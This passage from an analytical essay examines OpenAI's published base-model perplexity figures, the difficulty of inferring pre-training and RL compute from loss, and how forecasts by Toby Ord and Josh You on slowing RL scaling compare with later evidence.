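| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI measured these figures on its internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Pachocki writes that the model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

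Microsoft's figure can be compared with OpenAI's because Microsoft AI tested MAI-2 Base on the same data, with OpenAI's permission, and the model uses the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suleyman said the result put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such comparisons are usually harder. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Suleyman's warning that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that a longer token contains more text and is harder to predict. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one divides it into four-byte tokens and the other into five-byte tokens. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00. That difference is almost as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. Suleyman has suggested reporting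 bits per byte instead, which would be the same for both models.

### Did base models stand still from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2?

OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a steep fall in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

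The benchmark scores fit this reading. GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Verified seems unlikely to come from a base model that predicts code only slightly better. OpenAI also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. We would expect large gains in ability with little change in loss if reasoning training produced most of the improvement.

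However, the flat stretch may be partly a measurement artifact, a concern Toby Ord has raised about the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. He also mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token covered 5% more of the test code on average, an equally good model's log-perplexity would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide a real improvement of the same size.

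Base models can also improve in ways that a test on one company's code would miss. They may know more facts, or handle more languages and images. A smaller model may reach the same loss as a larger one while taking less compute to run, and therefore less to train with RL. Raschka mentions that laboratories adjust the proportion of code in the training data. Reducing that proportion to make room for other subjects could improve a model overall without changing its loss on code.

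Outsiders can check this with open-weight models, because they can measure both the base model's loss and the finished model's ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, the score rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture.

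In open models, roughly half the pace of progress appears possible without a better base model, less than the "almost entirely" that Mowshowitz sees at OpenAI. The two findings needn't conflict, since they cover different companies and Ivanov isn't sure his result applies to closed models. His 52% covers everything outside pre-training, including distillation and longer answers as well as RL.

A flat loss curve may show that OpenAI's gains came mostly from later stages, but those stages could still have taken little compute. R1-Zero's RL, for example, took at most about 2% as many FLOP as its base model's pre-training.

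### Why loss gives neither amount of compute

Loss measures pre-training, but even pre-training compute is hard to infer from it because nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how much of its test data is unpredictable. This unknown minimum causes the same problem as the ceiling in the benchmark curve.

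Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 then requires the following increases in compute.

| Assumed floor | Increase in pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 21 times |
| 0.65 | About 310 times |

These figures also assume that OpenAI's methods stayed the same, but they changed. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. If better algorithms made pre-training five times as efficient, the middle estimate would drop from 21 times to about 4. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the question.

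The effect of algorithms on loss is also an argument for using loss in safety agreements. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, who prefers perplexity, which is calculated from loss, to compute because gains in efficiency are a large part of recent progress. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for those gains. But because better algorithms can lower loss without more compute, loss is a poor guide to how much compute a company has used.

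Loss by itself gives no information about RL compute. OpenAI's figures are for base models before reasoning training, so a model's log-perplexity would be 0.76 whether the company later used 1e23 or 1e26 FLOP for RL.

Loss could be more useful in combination with a benchmark score. Shen and colleagues' chess formula adds an expected score based on the base model's loss, f(L), to a gain of g for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Solving it for RL compute gives

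C_RL = 10^(20 + (score − f(L)) / g)

This accounts for an improved base model through f(L). But g depends on the number of parameters and pre-training tokens, which closed companies don't disclose, and the result is very sensitive to errors. If g were 0.05, an error of 0.05 in the predicted score would change the estimate of RL compute tenfold. The typical error for the largest chess models was 0.048. No one has fitted such a formula to frontier language models.

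### Comparisons that would help

The most useful evidence would come from several checkpoints of one RL run, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. They share a base model, so pre-training can't explain the differences between them. A tester would give them all the same questions, harness and token limit. The questions would have to be new, to avoid contamination, and hard enough that the last checkpoint still scored well below the maximum.

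With the base model's score as R0, three checkpoints are enough to calculate A, B and Cmid, provided the developer gives their compute relative to one another. More than three would show whether the curve fits. Compute would still be known only in relative terms, but a FLOP figure for any one checkpoint would be enough to convert the entire run's compute to FLOP.

Repeating the test with different token limits would separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. If a late checkpoint with 8,000 tokens did as well as an early one with 32,000, the extra RL would have cut the answer length needed for that score by a factor of four. Testing at limits well beyond the longest training rollouts would measure what Tillman calls compute extrapolation, provided the developer also disclosed the length of those rollouts.

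Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, but some come close. Cursor's Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 share a pre-trained model, and Composer 1.5 scored 6.2 points higher on the company's own benchmark after the twentyfold increase in RL. That is about 4.8 points per tenfold increase if the factor of 20 refers to compute. Two scores aren't enough to tell where scores would level off, and some of the gain may have come from longer answers or a better training recipe.

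Laboratories keep checkpoints of this kind. OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1 plots accuracy at many levels of training compute, so the company had already run most of the experiment. It would only need to label the horizontal axis and state how many tokens the model could use at each point.

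## Forecasts built on these estimates, and how they have fared

Forecasters have used OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 even though the axes were not fully labeled. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long RL compute could keep growing at its early pace. Later that year, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, asked how much that growth was improving the models' abilities. Both expected progress from RL to slow once it was no longer a small part of training, though for different reasons.

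### When RL catches up with the largest training runs

o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out four months later. Josh You considered what would happen if that pace continued, with a tenfold increase every three to five months. Total compute in the largest training runs was growing much more slowly, at about four times a year. RL is one part of a training run, so it can outgrow the whole only until it makes up most of it. After that, RL compute can grow no faster than the total.

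When RL catches up depends on how far behind it started. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs used more than 1e26 FLOP in total. Josh You had no figure for o3's RL compute, but he estimated that R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra each used at least about 1e23 FLOP for RL, so he doubted that the gap was many orders of magnitude. He wrote that if the leading RL runs were close to R1's in size, RL would probably catch up by 2026.

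His argument can be written as a formula. If RL compute starts at S FLOP and grows tenfold every m months, it catches up after

t = log10(1e26 / S) / (1/m − 0.05) months.

The 0.05 is fourfold annual growth expressed in powers of ten per month. The table counts from May 2025 and assumes the largest runs at that time used exactly 1e26 FLOP.

| Largest RL stage in May 2025 | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
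|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | April 2026 | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| 1e24 FLOP | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| 1e25 FLOP | September 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |

At the middle pace, each factor of ten in the unknown starting point moves the date by five months, so errors in the starting point affect the forecast fairly little. The two earlier estimates of o3's RL compute, 6e24 and 2.6e23 FLOP, differ 23-fold, but using the lower one instead of the higher only moves the crossing from November 2025 to June 2026.

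After that, compute would grow fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four. Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well. Developers could run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, and could continue to do so.

The ceiling is also somewhat flexible. Final training runs take a minority of research compute, so a company can move chips from experiments to RL. Raising the share for final runs from a tenth of research compute to three tenths would triple their compute, but RL growing tenfold every four months would use up that gain in about two months. A leading laboratory can also grow its compute faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational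 AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Ord's slopes

Ord compared how steeply o1's accuracy on AIME rises with RL compute and with test-time compute, using two charts that each cover about a hundredfold range. He then checked the RL slope against the o3 chart.

| Type of compute | Increase | Accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
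| RL, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL, earliest o1 to final o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much test-time compute. At the two RL slopes, it takes roughly 4,000 to 7,000 times as much RL compute, which Ord rounds to 10,000. His rule of thumb is that the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten of RL compute as of test-time compute, so using ten times as much RL compute helps about as much as using three times as many tokens.

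In another OpenAI chart, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as this rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks, which Ord suggests would fit a further tenfold increase. This is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute and a better base model could have had the same effect.

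Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. He cites two studies that equate a hundredfold increase in training compute with a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. If RL needs twice as many powers of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, one such step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. That figure is fragile because the ratio multiplies an exponent. With 1.5 times as many powers of ten, the increase would be about 30,000-fold.

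In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord gives a reason to expect poor returns from RL. For most of pre-training, a model can learn perhaps 3 bits of information from each token. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, an entire rollout provides at most 1 bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pre-training. Ord warns that the comparison may matter less than it seems, because finding out whether a solution worked can be more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

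A commenter on Ord's work pointed out that this explanation doesn't account for the slope, because if RL were always 30,000 times less efficient, its curve would shift to the right without becoming flatter. Ord agreed and suggested that longer rollouts might explain the slope. R1-Zero's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute therefore allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half that amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord offered this only as a rough sketch, but if it is right, developers could improve the returns by keeping rollouts short.

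### The cost of another tenfold increase

Low returns matter little while RL is a small part of training. If r is the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, increasing RL compute tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| Ratio before | Ratio after | Total training compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |

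Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. He takes xAI's launch slide as a sign that Grok 4 had reached the start of the last row. By his estimate, RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, which had at most doubled total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly the whole cost of training as well, which he considers impossible in the foreseeable future. He expected RL to grow by another factor of 10 or 100 before reaching "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

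GPU-hours are a better unit for this argument than FLOP, because developers pay for chips even when they sit idle. At the utilization rates used earlier, RL with 10% as many FLOP as pre-training takes 35% as much machine time. A tenfold increase in RL then multiplies total machine time by 3.3 but total FLOP by only 1.8, so RL becomes expensive sooner than one would expect from FLOP alone.

Whether a tenfold increase in RL is too expensive depends on the alternative. By Ord's rule, a company could get the same gain by tripling the tokens per answer, which triples the cost of serving customers. If serving a model costs as much as training it, increasing RL is cheaper as long as the RL cost before the increase is below about 29% of the pre-training cost. That limit rises to 80% if serving costs twice as much as training, and to 800% if it costs four times as much. Anthropic's accounts suggested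 that serving cost very roughly two to four times as much as final training runs. A company in that position might reasonably keep increasing RL after it had stopped being cheap, even if Ord's slopes are correct.

### The replies to Ord

Ord believes the main benefit of RL is teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 points higher than its predecessor on a set of hard mathematics problems. Ord attributed 6 of those points to better answers at the same length and 28 to answers up to 30 times as long. Ho and Berg estimated a more even split for the same pair of models.

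According to Ord, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, objected that RL makes models much better with the same number of tokens, and Josh You objected that the jump in answer length would happen only once, with later gains coming from more RL. Ord thinks the OpenAI charts are clear evidence against both objections, but they seem less decisive than that. o3 does better than o1 with the same number of tokens, as Hendrycks would expect, and the disagreement is over whether that gain is large enough to justify the compute it took.

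Another commenter argued that Ord's exchange rate leaves out the most important effect of RL. Every model stops benefiting from extra tokens at some point, and RL raises the score at which this happens. If the exchange rate held everywhere, a version of Grok 4 with a ten-thousandth of the RL could match the finished model by thinking for 100 times as long, which seems unlikely. Ord agreed that RL makes longer answers useful, but replied that developers then have to pay for those answers every time someone uses the model, so the cost of each use still rises.

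The commenter also expected customers to pay far more for a model that could complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord was skeptical, noting that many consumers pay about $1 a day and that most could never pay $1,000. He thought large increases were more plausible for programming, though he was skeptical even there.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely with longer answers, but argues that the cost falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold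 a year. It cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do especially well on them.

Epoch AI also thinks Ord's 10,000-fold figure has too little data behind it, since he had to read slopes from a few points on unlabelled axes. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the required increase in RL from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for test-time compute. Whether OpenAI could make such an improvement is unclear, because the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3 and OpenAI may have started with something better than plain GRPO. Still, the slope varies so much with the training recipe that it is a poor basis for predictions about a millionfold increase.

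### RL compute since the forecasts

Ord gave a more specific timetable in February 2026. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he guessed that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, which implies that RL then used around 10% as much compute as pre-training. He thought another tenfold increase was possible after that, because GPT-4.5 had already taken ten times as much compute as earlier models. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought growth in compute would become about half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020.

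This fits the earlier forecast quite well. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close a tenfold gap with the frontier, which is also growing, in about five months, by July 2026.

Josh You doesn't appear to have published a revision of his RL forecast. His Epoch AI page, which lists his work up to November 2026, has no title about it. The page does include estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A tenfold increase would take 20 months at Anthropic's rate and 25 at OpenAI's. Compute grows somewhat faster than spending as chips improve, so his assumption of fourfold annual growth in the largest runs still looks reasonable.

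The public evidence on when RL compute caught up with pre-training compute is mixed. If xAI's slide is accurate, xAI reached that point in July 2025, only two months after the forecast. Cursor's similar claim for Composer 1.5 is weak evidence because the size of the base model is unknown. Ord doubted in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached that point, and none of them has since published a figure that would confirm it.

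Data-center capacity provides a better test of whether growth has slowed. Four tenfold increases between April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and August 2026 would have multiplied the company's RL compute by 10,000. If o3 used 2.6e23 FLOP, the low estimate, a training run after those increases would have needed 2.6e27 FLOP. At 10% utilization, that run would have occupied all the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for about six months. If o3 used 6e24 FLOP, the run would have taken more than 11 years on the same capacity.

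OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments, so growth at that pace almost certainly ended before August 2026. Slower growth could have continued, since a tenfold increase every five months from the low starting point would have required a run of about 4e26 FLOP, which was within OpenAI's means. Josh You was therefore probably right that RL growth would have to slow by about 2026, but the exact date is unknown.

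Safety concerns also slowed RL in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI held back some of its RL runs. Neither forecast included this possibility.

### Why steady progress doesn't settle the question

Overall AI progress has not visibly slowed. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A later Epoch AI analysis shows steady growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

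From o1 to o3, RL compute grew tenfold and the index rose 4.4 points, from 142.7 to 147.1. If RL produced the entire gain, RL compute would have to grow about 1,500-fold each year to sustain 14 points a year on its own. With only fourfold growth, RL would add less than 3 points a year, and other improvements would have to supply more than 11. These estimates are rough, because the uncertainty in the two scores means that the gain could have been anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, and OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of RL. Even so, if RL growth slowed, the index could keep rising at the same rate only with large gains from other sources.

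Some of the gains could have come from better base models. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell steeply in 2026 after changing little for almost three years, which suggests that pre-training was contributing more again. More efficient RL could also have helped, since better tasks and algorithms get more out of the same compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis wrote in January that major gains were coming from increases in RL compute itself. If growth in RL compute slowed only in the spring or summer, the slowdown might not have affected released models by September.

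Test-time compute could also have filled the gap. Benchmark scores don't account for the compute used to produce the answers, so a model can keep setting records by using more tokens. For this reason, Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete kept rising partly because of higher spending on inference. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. If those rates continue, developers will find it increasingly hard to give every customer much longer answers.

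Benchmarks may also make RL look more broadly useful than it is. In the February discussion, Ord noted that RL mainly improves skills that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train. Benchmarks often test the same skills, so a model's scores could keep rising while it improves much less at other work.

The index is therefore compatible with a slowdown in RL compute, and it is too early to use it as evidence against Ord's forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027. Annual gains well below 14 points would fit that forecast, but weaker pre-training or limits on answer length could also cause them.
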